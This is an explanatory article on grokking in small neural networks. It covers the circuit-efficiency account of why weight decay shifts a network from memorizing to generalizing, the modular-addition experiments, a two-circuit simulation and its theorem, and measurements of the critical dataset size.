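# Circuit efficiency and the competition between memorizing and generalizing solutions in grokking

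## Grokking, circuits and weight decay

Some neural networks show a pattern called grokking during training. The network fits its training data almost perfectly, keeps failing on new data for a long time, and then begins to get the new data right, although nobody has changed the data or the training procedure. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes these step by step until the function's outputs match a set of examples. Grokking is puzzling because the network changes so much when further training can barely improve its fit to those examples.

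*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes that such a network contains two mechanisms for the same task. The mechanism that memorizes the training examples forms quickly. The one that follows the rule behind the data forms slowly, but it can give equally confident answers with smaller parameters. Training often includes weight decay, which favors small parameters, so the network gradually shifts from the memorized examples to the rule.

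Researchers at OpenAI discovered and named grokking, first reporting it in a 2021 workshop paper. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network used in today's language models, to fill in the missing entries of tables for operations such as division modulo 97. In their best-known run, the network saw half of the table. It fitted that half in fewer than 1,000 training steps, showed very little sign of generalizing before step 100,000, and needed close to 1,000,000 steps to get the other half right. Generalization took longer with less data. On one task, when the training set was around 25–30% of the table, removing each further 1% of data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40–50%. Of the changes to training that they compared, weight decay helped most, more than halving the data needed relative to most of the others. However,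 the million-step run used no weight decay, so the circuit-efficiency explanation in its original form does not cover it.

### The modular-addition experiment

Most of the later work uses a simpler task, addition modulo a prime number, which the research group Google PAIR describes as essentially the fruit fly of grokking. With the prime 113, the network receives two numbers between 0 and 112 and must give their sum, minus 113 if the sum is 113 or more. For example, the answer for 60 and 70 is 130 − 113 = 17. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, few enough to test a network on every pair left out of its training. The network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, with nothing to indicate that 60 comes after 59.

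In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) set up the version that others have copied. They trained a one-layer transformer on a random 30% of the sums, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training set, with one parameter update per epoch. Accuracy on the training sums quickly reached 100%, but accuracy on the test sums stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then climbed to nearly 100%. The timing varies a good deal between runs. In one run that Varma and colleagues picked at random, with the same architecture, the network had fitted its training data by step 200 and generalized well by step 6,000.

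The delay before the network generalizes depends on how much of the data it is trained on. When Nanda and colleagues trained on 60% or more of the sums, training and test performance improved together, so there was no grokking. With 10% or 20%, the network had still not generalized when training ended. It also failed to generalize without weight decay or another form of regularization.

### Why training continues after a perfect score

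For each question the network produces 113 numbers, one for each possible answer. These scores are the logits. A standard formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total. The cross-entropy loss, which training tries to lower, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer, averaged over the training examples. For a single example this comes to

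log(1 + Σ exp(wrong logit − right logit)),

where the sum runs over all the wrong answers.

Accuracy depends only on whether the right logit is the largest. Once it is the largest on every training example, accuracy can't improve, but the loss can still fall. Multiplying every logit by the same factor greater than 1 makes each difference in the formula more negative, which lowers the loss. Varma and colleagues prove this for any classifier with perfect training accuracy. If the right answer leads each of the 112 wrong ones by 10, the loss is about 0.005. Doubling all the logits raises the lead to 20 and lowers the loss to about 0.0000002. The loss never reaches zero, which is why Nanda and colleagues object to the common summary that a grokking network generalizes "after achieving zero loss". Because the loss can always fall further, gradient descent, which moves each parameter in whatever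 direction lowers the loss, keeps pushing logits up, and the easy way to do that is to make the parameters larger.

Weight decay pushes back. Write θ for the full list of parameters and ‖θ‖ for the parameter norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. Training with weight decay then lowers

loss = cross-entropy + α · ½‖θ‖²,

where the constant α sets how strong the decay is. The slope of the second term with respect to any one parameter is α times that parameter, so every parameter feels a pull toward zero in proportion to its size. (AdamW, the optimizer in these experiments, shrinks the parameters directly at each step instead of adding a term to the loss, so the formula is a slight idealization.) As the logits grow, the remaining gain in cross-entropy dwindles while the cost of further growth rises. Training settles where the two balance. Parameter norm thus works like a budget,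 and it matters which mechanism in the network turns it into logits most cheaply.

### Two circuits for one table

Varma and colleagues call such a mechanism a circuit. Interpretability researchers often use the word for a component that does a small part of a task, but here it always means a mechanism that could do the whole task, from the input to the logits. A memorizing circuit fits the training sums one by one and fails on the others, while a generalizing circuit implements addition modulo 113 and works on all of them. Each term covers a family of circuits, since different parameter settings can carry out the same algorithm.

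Varma and colleagues write that they do not understand the memorizing circuit's algorithm, but they note that it comes in at least two versions, one of which gives the same answer to 60 + 70 and 70 + 60. The generalizing circuit is far better understood, because Nanda and colleagues analyzed their trained network and found that it adds using trigonometry.

Place the numbers 0 to 112 at equal distances around a circle, so that each number corresponds to an angle. Then 60 sits at 191.2 degrees and 70 at 223.0 degrees. The two angles add up to 414.2 degrees, which is one full turn plus 54.2 degrees, and 54.2 degrees is the position of 17. Going around the circle has taken care of subtracting 113. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and its middle layers combine them by the textbook identities

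cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb),

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb),

where *a* and *b* are the two inputs and *w* is 2π*k*/113 for a whole number *k*, the frequency. The last layers then compute cos(w(a + b − c)) for every candidate answer *c*. This equals 1 for the right answer and less for every other.

With *k* = 1 the method would work poorly. The candidate 18 lies only 3.2 degrees from 17 and would score 0.998, almost as much as the right answer. A higher frequency winds the numbers around the circle *k* times and moves neighbors apart, and by adding the cosines for several frequencies the network makes sure that a wrong answer which does well on one does badly on others. The main network of Nanda and colleagues used five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 60 + 70, the five cosines for 17 are all 1 and add up to 5. For 18 they are roughly 0.71,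 −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, which add up to about −2. (The actual network gives the five somewhat unequal weights.)

The evidence for this reading is unusually strong. A weighted sum of those five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the logits. When Nanda and colleagues deleted every component of the logits outside the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, so the deleted components were mostly noise. Removing the directions that carry the key frequencies from the network's last hidden layer instead raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that would result from assigning equal probability to all 113 answers.

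Later work has found the method in more places and also found its limits. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended it to other operations, such as the composition of permutations. The number of key frequencies varies, from two to nine among the transformers that Nanda and colleagues analyzed. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites evidence that other training settings lead to qualitatively different mechanisms. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks multiply modulo a prime by turning the problem into addition. Every nonzero number modulo the prime is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying two of them amounts to adding their exponents. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that even image-generating networks that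 learn modular addition from pictures grok it with periodic features and the same kind of identities.

### The explanation and where it came from

In this explanation, the memorizing circuit forms early in training because it is quick to learn, and the training loss drops. The generalizing circuit forms more slowly. Once it is partly formed, both circuits produce correct logits for the training sums, but the generalizing circuit needs less parameter norm to produce a logit of a given size, which is what Varma and colleagues mean by calling it more efficient. Gradient descent can now lower the total loss by gradually strengthening the generalizing circuit and weakening the memorizing one. Training accuracy doesn't change during this shift, since both circuits answer the training sums correctly. On the test sums, the memorizing circuit's wrong answers outweigh the generalizing circuit's right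 ones until the memorizing circuit has weakened enough, and then test accuracy rises sharply.

Measurements by Nanda and colleagues fit this picture of a slow exchange with a sudden visible result. They repeatedly deleted the five key frequencies from the logits during training and checked how much worse the network fit the training data. Up to epoch 1,400, the network was memorizing and did not use those frequencies. From then until epoch 9,400, deleting them did steadily more damage, although test loss stayed flat. The memorizing remnants disappeared and test loss fell sharply only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000. The sum of squared parameters fell gently in the middle period and sharply in the last. This timing alone does not establish a causal link, but in a run without weight decay, deleting the frequencies never became more damaging, which suggests that the generalizing circuit had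 not formed at all.

In 2022 this was one idea among many. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark's *Omnigrok* (2022) listed attempts to explain grokking by the slow formation of good internal representations, by "slingshots" (an instability that arises with certain optimizers), and by a random walk among parameter settings that all fit the data. They proposed an explanation based on the size of the parameters at the start of training. Liu later observed in *Competing Theories of Grokking* (2023) that all the theories involve a memorizing solution, a generalizing solution, and some force that moves the network from one to the other. The theories disagree about the details, including what the force is.

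*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, which Nanda and Tom Lieberum published online in August 2022, outlines the idea that became circuit efficiency. They reasoned that weight decay favors the simpler solution. Memorizing gets more complex with every added example and the general rule does not, so at some amount of data the rule becomes the simpler of the two, and grokking should appear just above that point. For five-digit addition, they located this region by hand at around 700 examples. They also suggested that the rule comes late because its parts are of little use until they work together, so training does little to strengthen any of them at first. Appendix E of the 2023 paper by Nanda and colleagues made the claim more precise by saying that the generalizing solution has smaller parameters than the memorizing one *at the same training loss*. The comparison is meaningless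 without equal losses, because a solution can always reach lower loss with larger parameters. This claim is very nearly the definition of efficiency, though Nanda and colleagues offered it as speculation.

Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, reached the same structure while seeking a common account of grokking and double descent, the pattern in which test performance improves, worsens and then improves again. In their model, a network learns several patterns at different speeds, and grokking occurs when a slow pattern that generalizes well is "ultimately favored by the training regime" but the network first learns faster patterns that generalize poorly. The model reproduces the typical curves, but they put this preference in by hand, calling it inductive bias, which means any built-in tendency of training toward some solutions over others. They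 guessed that weight decay speeds up grokking by hindering memorization, but their model has no term for weight decay.

Most of this explanation was in place before Varma and colleagues, who acknowledge both forerunners. They replaced "simpler" and "favored" with a measurable quantity, the logit a circuit produces for a given parameter norm, and derived consequences that nobody had yet looked for. The memorizing circuit should become less efficient as the dataset grows, while the generalizing circuit's efficiency stays the same, which implies a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient. A network that has grokked should lose its ability to generalize if training continues on a dataset well below that size. Near that size, a network might reach only partial generalization, though the theory allowed this outcome without requiring it. Such predictions matter because a general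 preference for simplicity can be made to fit almost any training curve after the fact.

The sharper definition also changes the interpretation of an older result. When Nanda and colleagues used the smaller prime 53, their networks never generalized at the usual strength of weight decay but did at five times that strength. They supposed that such a small table is easy to memorize, so stronger decay is needed to favor the rule over memorization. If efficiency determines which circuit wins out, this explanation cannot be right, because a larger α scales the penalty on both circuits equally and leaves their order unchanged. Stronger decay could only speed up the switch to the generalizing circuit, and the networks that failed to generalize would have needed more training time.

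## A simulation with two hand-built circuits

According to Varma and colleagues, three conditions are together enough to produce grokking:

- The task has a generalizing circuit as well as a memorizing one, and both fit the training data.
- The generalizing circuit is more efficient, so it reaches the same training loss with a smaller parameter norm.
- The network learns the generalizing circuit more slowly, so the memorizing circuit is the stronger of the two early in training.

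In 2023, Varma and colleagues wrote a small simulation to vary a circuit's efficiency and learning speed separately, which nobody can do in a transformer. They built both circuits by hand, and gradient descent adjusted only how strongly each one contributed to the output.

### Two lookup tables

Each circuit in the simulation is a fixed lookup table that assigns logits to 113 possible answers, the same number as in the modular-addition task. On every training and test example, the generalizing table assigns a logit of 1 to the right answer and 0 to the other 112. The memorizing table does the same on training examples, but on each test example it assigns 1 to a particular wrong answer and 0 to all the others, including the right one.

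The simulated network multiplies the generalizing table by a weight *g* and the memorizing table by a weight *m*, and adds the results. On a training example the right answer then has the logit *g* + *m* and every other answer has 0, so the cross-entropy loss is

log(1 + 112·exp(−(g + m))).

On a test example the right answer has the logit *g*, one wrong answer has *m*, and the remaining 111 have 0. The loss there is

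log(1 + (exp(m) + 111)·exp(−g)).

The training loss depends only on the sum of the two weights. Suppose the sum is 9. If the memorizing table has all the weight, the training loss is 0.014 and the test loss is 9.0, which is worse than the 4.7 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. If the generalizing table has weight 8 and the memorizing table has weight 1, the training loss is still 0.014, but the test loss is 0.037. Since both states fit the training data equally well, only weight decay can favor one over the other.

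### The cost of a logit

A lookup table has no parameters, so Varma and colleagues had to assign it a parameter norm. They write *P* for a circuit's norm at weight 1. Both tables produce logits of the same size at that weight, so the table with the lower *P* is more efficient.

For other weights, the simulation uses a property of simple layered networks. In a network with κ layers, no added constants, and ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, multiplying every parameter by *c* multiplies the output by c^κ. With two layers, for example, doubling all the parameters quadruples the logits. Multiplying the logits by *w* therefore requires multiplying the parameters by w^(1/κ). A circuit with weight *w* thus has the norm w^(1/κ)·P, and weight decay adds a penalty proportional to α times the sum of w^(2/κ)·P² over the two circuits. In the simulation, κ is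 a setting and need not be a whole number. All three published runs use κ = 1.2, so doubling a circuit's logits multiplies its squared norm by about 3.2.

The model still needs a way to make one circuit learn slowly. If gradient descent adjusted *g* and *m* directly, the cross-entropy loss would have the same gradient for both. Varma and colleagues therefore make each weight the product of two subweights, g = g₁·g₂ and m = m₁·m₂, and train the subweights instead. The loss gradient for g₁ is proportional to g₂, and vice versa, so both change slowly while they are small. As one grows, the other grows faster, until the falling loss and the rising penalty stop the growth. Each weight follows an S-shaped curve, and the subweights' starting values determine how long the initial flat stretch lasts.

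Both g₁ and m₁ start at 0, so every logit is initially zero. To make generalization slow, Varma and colleagues start m₂ at 1 and g₂ at 0.005. At the first step, the gradient on g₁ is therefore 200 times smaller than the gradient on m₁. Any change in g₁ also has 200 times less effect, because it is multiplied by g₂. As a result, the generalizing weight *g* initially grows 40,000 times more slowly than the memorizing weight *m*. The penalty depends only on *g* and *m*, not on how they are split into subweights, so the experimenter can set speed and efficiency independently.

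### Three runs

The runs share a weight-decay strength α of 0.005 and a learning rate of 0.01. They differ in two settings.

| Run | *P*, generalizing | *P*, memorizing | Start of g₂ | Start of m₂ | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | 1 | 2 | 0.005 | 1 | Falls after a long delay |
| Generalizing circuit costs more | 4 | 2 | 0.005 | 1 | Stays high |
| Equal learning speeds | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Falls together with training loss |

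With all three conditions in place, the memorizing weight rises quickly and the training loss drops. The generalizing weight starts to grow noticeably only around step 2,500. As it takes over from the memorizing weight, the test loss falls. The total parameter norm also falls, because the logits now come mostly from the generalizing circuit, which needs less parameter norm to produce the same logits. Gradient descent on just four parameters therefore reproduces the standard grokking curves.

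When Varma and colleagues raised the generalizing circuit's *P* from 1 to 4, making it half as efficient as the memorizing circuit, the generalizing circuit's weight never grew and the test loss stayed high. This run distinguishes the circuit-efficiency explanation from the simpler idea that a network trained for long enough will eventually find the rule and keep it. The generalizing circuit was still available and just as correct, but weight decay favored the memorizing circuit.

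Raising the starting value of g₂ to 1 removed the delay. Cross-entropy then pulled equally on both circuits, while weight decay held the memorizing circuit back more strongly, so the generalizing circuit was at least as strong throughout training and test loss stayed close to training loss. Something similar happens in real networks. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured how long small transformers took to generalize on modular division and to memorize random answers with the same information content. In networks that generalized faster than they memorized, the shortest delay among ten runs was zero. Song and Ye point out that the comparison is imperfect because some memorization may occur while a network is learning to generalize.

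### How weight decay divides the logits

The runs show how the weights move over time. Where they should end up is a question that Varma and colleagues can answer exactly, and their answer is Theorem D.4. It covers any number of circuits, with norms Pᵢ and weights wᵢ, under the assumption that all of them produce identical logits on the training data. The penalty can use any L_q norm, which is the *q*-th root of the sum of the parameters' absolute values raised to the power *q*. Ordinary weight decay has q = 2. At the lowest possible total loss, one of two things holds:

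- If κ is at least *q*, every circuit except the cheapest has weight zero.
- If κ is below *q*, each circuit has a weight proportional to Pᵢ^(−qκ/(q−κ)).

The reasoning is easiest to follow as a matter of prices. Because the circuits give identical logits on the training data, moving a little weight from one to another leaves the training loss unchanged, and only the penalty matters. Adding a small amount of weight to a circuit raises the penalty by an amount proportional to

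α·P^q·w^(q/κ − 1),

which is the price of that circuit's next bit of logit. When κ is below *q*, the exponent on *w* is positive. The price starts at zero and rises as the circuit gets more weight, so the first bit of any circuit is almost free, even an inefficient one. The cheapest way to reach a given total is to spread the weight until all the prices are equal. Setting P^q·w^(q/κ − 1) to the same value for every circuit and solving for *w* gives the formula in the theorem.

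When κ is above *q*, the exponent is negative, so the marginal penalty falls as a circuit gets more weight, and the best allocation puts all the weight on the most efficient circuit. When κ = *q*, the marginal penalty is constant and the most efficient circuit again gets all the weight. In an interview with Varma, Daniel Filan, host of the AI-safety research podcast AXRP (2024), compared the cases of κ below and above *q* to investing with diminishing and increasing returns, respectively.

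The strength of weight decay, α, multiplies every circuit's marginal penalty by the same factor, so it cancels when the marginal penalties are set equal. Stronger decay lowers the total logit but doesn't change how it is divided between the circuits. In the simulation, a test answer is right exactly when *g* exceeds *m*, so final test accuracy doesn't depend on α. Varma and colleagues later tested the corresponding prediction on real networks by varying weight decay while shrinking the training set.

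For the simulation's own settings, q = 2 and κ = 1.2, the exponent is −2.4/0.8 = −3. With norms of 1 and 2, the weights are in the ratio 1 to 2⁻³, so the generalizing circuit gets 8 times the weight of the memorizing one. To see why this beats pure generalization, take weights of 1 and 1/8, for a total logit of 1.125, and compare the squared norms:

| How the network produces a logit of 1.125 | Squared norm |
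|---|---|
| Generalizing 1, memorizing 1/8 | 1 + 4·(1/8)^(5/3) = 1.125 |
| Generalizing alone | 1.125^(5/3) ≈ 1.22 |
| Memorizing alone | 4·1.125^(5/3) ≈ 4.87 |

The mixture's squared norm equals its logit only by coincidence. For the same logit, pure memorization has four times the squared norm of pure generalization, yet the mixture's squared norm is about 8% lower than that of pure generalization. This is because getting the last eighth of a logit from the generalizing circuit, which already has a weight of 1, adds more squared norm than getting it from a memorizing circuit that starts at zero. If κ were 4 instead, the squared norm would grow only as the square root of the weight. The same mixture would then have a squared norm of 2.41, compared with 1.06 for pure generalization, so no memorization would remain.

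In the run with the less efficient generalizing circuit, that circuit had a norm of 4 and the memorizing circuit had a norm of 2. By the formula, the best division gives the generalizing circuit one eighth of the memorizing circuit's weight rather than none. Even if training had reached that point, every test answer would still have been wrong.

In the AXRP interview, Varma also predicted from the case of small κ that a network that has grokked should keep a little memorization even when its training set is large, and so should do slightly better on its training data than on new data. (The losses of 0.014 and 0.037 in the earlier example, where the weights were 8 and 1, show such a gap.) He said that the gap does exist in practice, and suggested predicting its size from measurements of the two circuits' efficiency. That would be a much stricter test than checking that a gap exists, since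 one would expect a small gap under many theories of learning.

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) analyzes a model that falls exactly on the boundary between the two cases. Its one useful feature has the coefficient *u*·*v*, a product of two parameters. For a given positive product, *u*² + *v*² is smallest when *u* and *v* are equal, where it equals 2*uv*. The squared penalty on the two parameters therefore acts as a penalty proportional to their product, which corresponds to κ = 2. The subweights in Varma and colleagues' simulation have the same form. If they had applied weight decay directly to the subweights, scaled by each circuit's P², the memorizing circuit's best weight would have been zero. Whether memorization survives in their example therefore depends on the separate penalty formula and on setting κ to 1.2.

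### How far the model resembles a network

Varma and colleagues present the simulation as a check that the three conditions are sufficient for grokking, and they say it makes no quantitative predictions about real training runs. The check succeeds, because the simulation contains the three conditions and very little else. The other two runs show that efficiency and slowness are also needed within this model, but they can't show that every case of grokking needs them. In the model of Gning and Dohmatob, for instance, grokking occurs without weight decay, and so without a penalty that could favor an efficient circuit.

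The simulation's largest simplification is that it treats the two circuits as independent. The penalty adds their squared norms, which would be exact if they occupied separate parameters. In the interview, Varma called this independence "completely unrealistic". When a network is memorizing, much of its parameter norm is in the same weights as after it generalizes, far more than would be expected by chance. Varma suspected that this happens because some parameters start out large and both circuits use them. On this view, one circuit grows partly by taking over parameters from the other, whereas in the simulation each lookup table keeps its content and only its multiplier changes.

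Real networks can also strengthen a circuit in ways that the model leaves out. Varma mentioned that under weight decay, a network with spare capacity does better to duplicate a circuit than to scale up all its parameters. In the worked example, the theorem implies that two copies of the generalizing circuit would each get 8 times the memorizing circuit's weight, and memorization's share of the total logit would drop from 1/9 to 1/17. How much memorization survives therefore depends on how many copies of each circuit a network can hold, which the theorem takes as given.

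In an online discussion of their paper, Varma and colleagues wrote that they had expected norms and logits in real networks to follow a power law like the one in the simulation's cost formula, but that nearly all their evidence seemed to contradict it. They added that confounding factors might be to blame, since they had measured memorization on networks trained with random answers. The right value of κ is also unclear. A one-layer transformer applies several matrices of parameters in succession, and if each counted as a layer, κ would be above 2 and no memorization should survive. The small gap that Varma reports suggests that some does. The 8-to-1 ratio depends on the value of κ, but the theorem's qualitative conclusion, that weight decay of any strength favors the more efficient circuit, holds whether κ is above or below 2.

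The assumption of identical training logits is also stronger than it may look. It makes the circuits perfect substitutes, so the best division between them depends only on *P*. If a real memorizing circuit were more confident on some examples and a generalizing circuit on others, a mixture could reach a lower training loss than either could alone, and the best division would depend on more than *P*. In the simulation, test accuracy jumps from 0% to 100% when *g* overtakes *m*, but real networks pass through intermediate values such as 50%. Varma attributed this to the generalizing circuit being more confident on some inputs than on others.

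The theorem describes the lowest point of the loss, which gradient descent may not reach. When κ is above 2, the formula implies that the penalty per unit of weight is extremely high for a circuit whose weight is near zero. A generalizing circuit that is only starting to form would therefore shrink back toward zero, even though switching to it completely would lower the loss. The simulation avoids this problem by using κ = 1.2, where the first bit of weight adds almost no penalty.

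### Why is the generalizing circuit slow?

The simulation reproduces the delay only because g₂ starts at 0.005. Varma said in the interview that the slow, S-shaped growth is put in "artificially" and that the rest of the theory then yields the right curves. The earlier model by Davies and colleagues also assumes the S-shape, but more directly. They describe each pattern that a network learns by an S-shaped curve and choose its steepness and the time of its midpoint. In the simulation by Varma and colleagues, gradient descent produces the S-shape but not the starting value that determines its timing. Their paper lists the cause of the slowness as a puzzle for future work.

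They do have a guess about the cause, which the subweights represent in simplified form. Like Nanda and Lieberum, they suspect that the parts of the generalizing circuit help little until they work together. Memorization has no such bottleneck. Varma suggested in the interview that a random network already contains most of what it needs to memorize and only has to learn the values, which it can do one example at a time.

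If all the parts of the generalizing circuit were missing at the start, however, nothing would push the network toward building any of them. For the same reason, g₂ has to start above zero in the simulation. Varma regarded the source of this first push as an open question but thought the most plausible answer was a lottery, in which the random starting parameters happen to contain very weak versions of the final circuits and training then amplifies them. The 2023 paper offers some support, since it notes that the key frequencies of a trained network are typically those that were strongest at initialization. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) works out such a lottery for two-layer networks. Several frequencies compete within each neuron, and their initial strength and the misalignment of their phases determine which prevails. This explains the first push and the choice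 of frequencies, but not why amplification takes so much longer than memorization.

The model of Gning and Dohmatob is more specific about the length of the delay. It has one useful feature and many features of pure noise, which correlate with the right answers in the training set by chance. The network fits the noise quickly, while the coefficient of the useful feature grows at a rate proportional to its own size and to the strength of the feature's signal. The delay is therefore inversely proportional to signal strength, but it grows only logarithmically as the starting coefficient shrinks. In one of their settings, with 400 examples, 360 noise features, a signal strength of 0.01 and no weight decay, making the starting coefficient ten times smaller adds about 1,150 units of training time, however small it already was. Their experiments match the logarithmic formula. A small starting coefficient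 can thus cause a long delay on its own only if it is extremely small, and a weak signal has a stronger effect. Gning and Dohmatob also give their network the useful feature from the start, and they leave models that have to discover it to future work.

On tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits, the size of the starting parameters seems to matter more. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark produced grokking on such tasks by making those parameters very large. In the online discussion, Varma and colleagues proposed that these tasks already have an efficient generalizing circuit and that large starting parameters make it develop slowly, though they did not know why. A reader suggested that the optimizer Adam takes steps of roughly fixed size, so large parameters change slowly relative to their size. That would slow both circuits and make a previously unnoticeable difference in their learning times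 visible. Varma and colleagues expected a different cause in modular arithmetic, where grokking does not need unusually large starting parameters.

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) described "Why does grokking take so long?" as a fundamental and unresolved question. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) gives some evidence that the slow part is finding the right internal structure. It describes networks trained with an additional objective that pushes their internal representations toward the true structure of the task. The fastest of them reached 95% test accuracy after 2,000 epochs, 2.75 times sooner than a network with the same random start and no additional objective. Pushing toward a coherent but wrong structure brought no speedup, and with a scrambled structure none of 20 networks generalized in the time available.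 Many of the networks pushed toward the correct structure also stalled instead of generalizing early. Still, the difference between the correct and the wrong structure fits the idea of a circuit whose parts are of little use until they match the task.

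## Measuring what memorizing and generalizing cost

In their simulation, Varma and colleagues set the generalizing circuit to be more efficient than the memorizing circuit. A real network has no such setting, so they also have to explain why following the rule would be more efficient than memorizing. They attribute the difference to the size of the training set.

### One more training example

Suppose someone trains a network with weight decay on a set of sums, then adds one sum and trains again on the larger set. The second network should not be more efficient than the first. If it were, it would also fit the original sums at a smaller norm, and the first round of training should have found it. So efficiency can only stay level or fall, on average, as the dataset grows.

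If the original network already answers the new sum correctly, the extra example barely changes the loss, and the same parameters remain the best choice. If it answers incorrectly, the example adds a large loss, and the network needs a larger parameter norm to remove it.

A generalizing circuit answers every new sum correctly, so its efficiency should not depend on the size of the dataset. A memorizing circuit gets a new sum right only by chance, about once in 113 tries, or because it treats sums like 60 + 70 and 70 + 60 alike and has already stored one of the pair. It has to change to fit nearly every other new sum, so its efficiency should keep falling as the dataset grows. This assumes that training finds the most efficient network that fits the data, which is only roughly true.

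### The critical dataset size

Fix some size of logit. Write P_gen for the norm that the generalizing circuit needs to produce it, and P_mem(D) for the norm that a memorizing circuit needs when the training set has D examples. P_gen is constant and P_mem(D) rises. For a handful of examples memorizing should be the cheaper option, since the trigonometric circuit needs its sines and cosines whether it answers four questions or 12,769. If memorizing starts out cheaper and ends up more expensive, the two costs cross at a dataset size D_crit where

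P_mem(D_crit) = P_gen.

This is the critical dataset size. Weight decay favors the generalizing circuit well above this size, so the network should grok there, and favors memorizing well below it, so the network should not.

The thought experiment establishes only that P_mem does not fall as the dataset grows. The claim that P_mem starts below P_gen is a separate guess. Whether it eventually rises above P_gen depends on the task, because the number of possible questions limits the size of the dataset. Addition modulo 5, for example, has 25 sums. If P_mem is still below P_gen at 25 answers, memorizing remains more efficient even for a network that trains on the whole table. There would be no unseen sums to test that network on, so nobody could tell from its answers which circuit it was using.

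The strength of weight decay, α, should not affect D_crit, because it multiplies the penalty on both circuits equally. However, stronger decay also lowers the logits at which training settles, so D_crit stays the same only if the ratio of the two penalties is the same at high and low logits. This holds in the simulation because both norms grow with the same power of the weight. Varma and colleagues failed to find such a power law in real networks, so independence from α is a prediction to test rather than a consequence of the definitions.

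### What experimenters see instead

Experimenters observe the critical dataset size only indirectly, through the observed threshold, which is the smallest dataset on which a network generalizes before training stops. Networks take longer to generalize when data is scarce, so a run can end while a network with more than the critical number of examples is still memorizing. The observed threshold can therefore be well above the critical size, and it should depend on weight decay even if the critical size does not.

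Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, gives an idea of how strongly. Kataria set up 384 combinations of network width, data, learning rate and weight decay for small networks without attention, on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97, with at most 150,000 training steps each. In the 297 runs that generalized, the time this took followed roughly

T ∝ D^(−2.04) · α^(−0.64),

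with weaker effects from width and somewhat weaker ones from learning rate. Solving for D at a fixed T shows what happens to the threshold. Weight decay ten times weaker about doubles the smallest dataset that generalizes in time, and a budget four times longer about halves it. These figures should not be carried down to very small datasets. Kataria's smallest was 30% of the table, most settings had a single run, and Varma and colleagues describe the time to grok as rising faster than exponentially when the dataset shrinks, which no power law can match.

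Kataria goes further and conjectures that below a weight decay of about 1.0, memorization is stable however long training lasts. Fewer than 60% of the runs generalized with a weight decay of 0.1, while nearly all did at 1.0 and above. The experiment cannot establish the conjecture because every run stopped at step 150,000. Many of the runs with weaker decay did generalize, and the rest might have done so with more training.

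Researchers use the same name for both quantities, which makes them easy to confuse. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) put the "critical data size" at about 25% of the table, but this is a threshold they observed in runs of 15,000 to 30,000 steps. For the prime 113, that is about 3,200 sums, whereas Varma and colleagues estimated the critical size at below 1,500, and one of their networks generalized fully from 1,532 sums after about 18 million epochs.

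Singh and colleagues also moved the threshold without adding any examples. Networks trained on 20% of the sums modulo 107 showed no generalization in 30,000 steps. The same kind of network generalized quickly when it was also trained to imitate the output probabilities of a network that had already grokked addition modulo 113. The experiment shows that the number of examples alone doesn't determine the observed threshold. It doesn't show which circuit is more efficient on 20% of the plain sums, because the output probabilities carry far more information than the correct answers alone.

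### Networks with a single circuit

In 2023, Varma and colleagues measured how much parameter norm memorizing and generalizing each require, using one-layer transformers that each contained only one kind of circuit. To isolate memorizing, they replaced the answers to the sums with random numbers. Because random answers follow no rule, the researchers assumed that the network used its entire parameter norm at the end of training to memorize. To isolate generalizing, they trained on large datasets and accepted a network only if more than 95% of its logit norm (the square root of the sum of its squared logits) matched the output pattern of the trigonometric circuit. They varied the dataset size, the strength of weight decay and the random seed, which determines the starting parameters. For each run, they recorded the dataset size, the parameter norm and the logit of the right answer.

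They then sorted the runs into six groups by logit and plotted norm against dataset size within each group. Each curve shows how much norm a network needs to maintain a given logit as the dataset grows. The required norm rises for memorizing networks but stays flat for generalizing ones. The memorizing networks also covered a much wider range of norms, and at the extremes some were more efficient than the generalizing ones, as must happen if the two efficiencies cross.

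The flat curves are more informative than the rising ones, since almost anyone would expect memorizing more random answers to take more norm. In an online discussion, Varma and colleagues reviewed the rival explanations of grokking and judged that none of them predicts anything about efficiency. The measurements therefore support circuit efficiency but aren't evidence against its rivals.

The measurements have two weak points. First, memorizing random answers may differ from memorizing true sums, and Varma and colleagues acknowledged in the same discussion that "maybe there's a relevant difference". At least one difference can be calculated. With random answers, 60 + 70 and 70 + 60 are separate facts, but a circuit that memorizes true sums can store them as one, which cuts the number of distinct facts in a random 30% of the table by about 15%. Second, the flat curves come only from large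 datasets. Small datasets produce few purely generalizing networks to measure, so extending the line down to the crossing is an extrapolation.

Results vary so much between seeds that the raw data on generalizing networks seem to contradict the theory, because networks with larger norms do not have visibly larger logits. Among runs with the same seed and dataset size that differ only in weight decay, norm and logit rise together as expected. Different seeds evidently lead to circuits of different efficiency.

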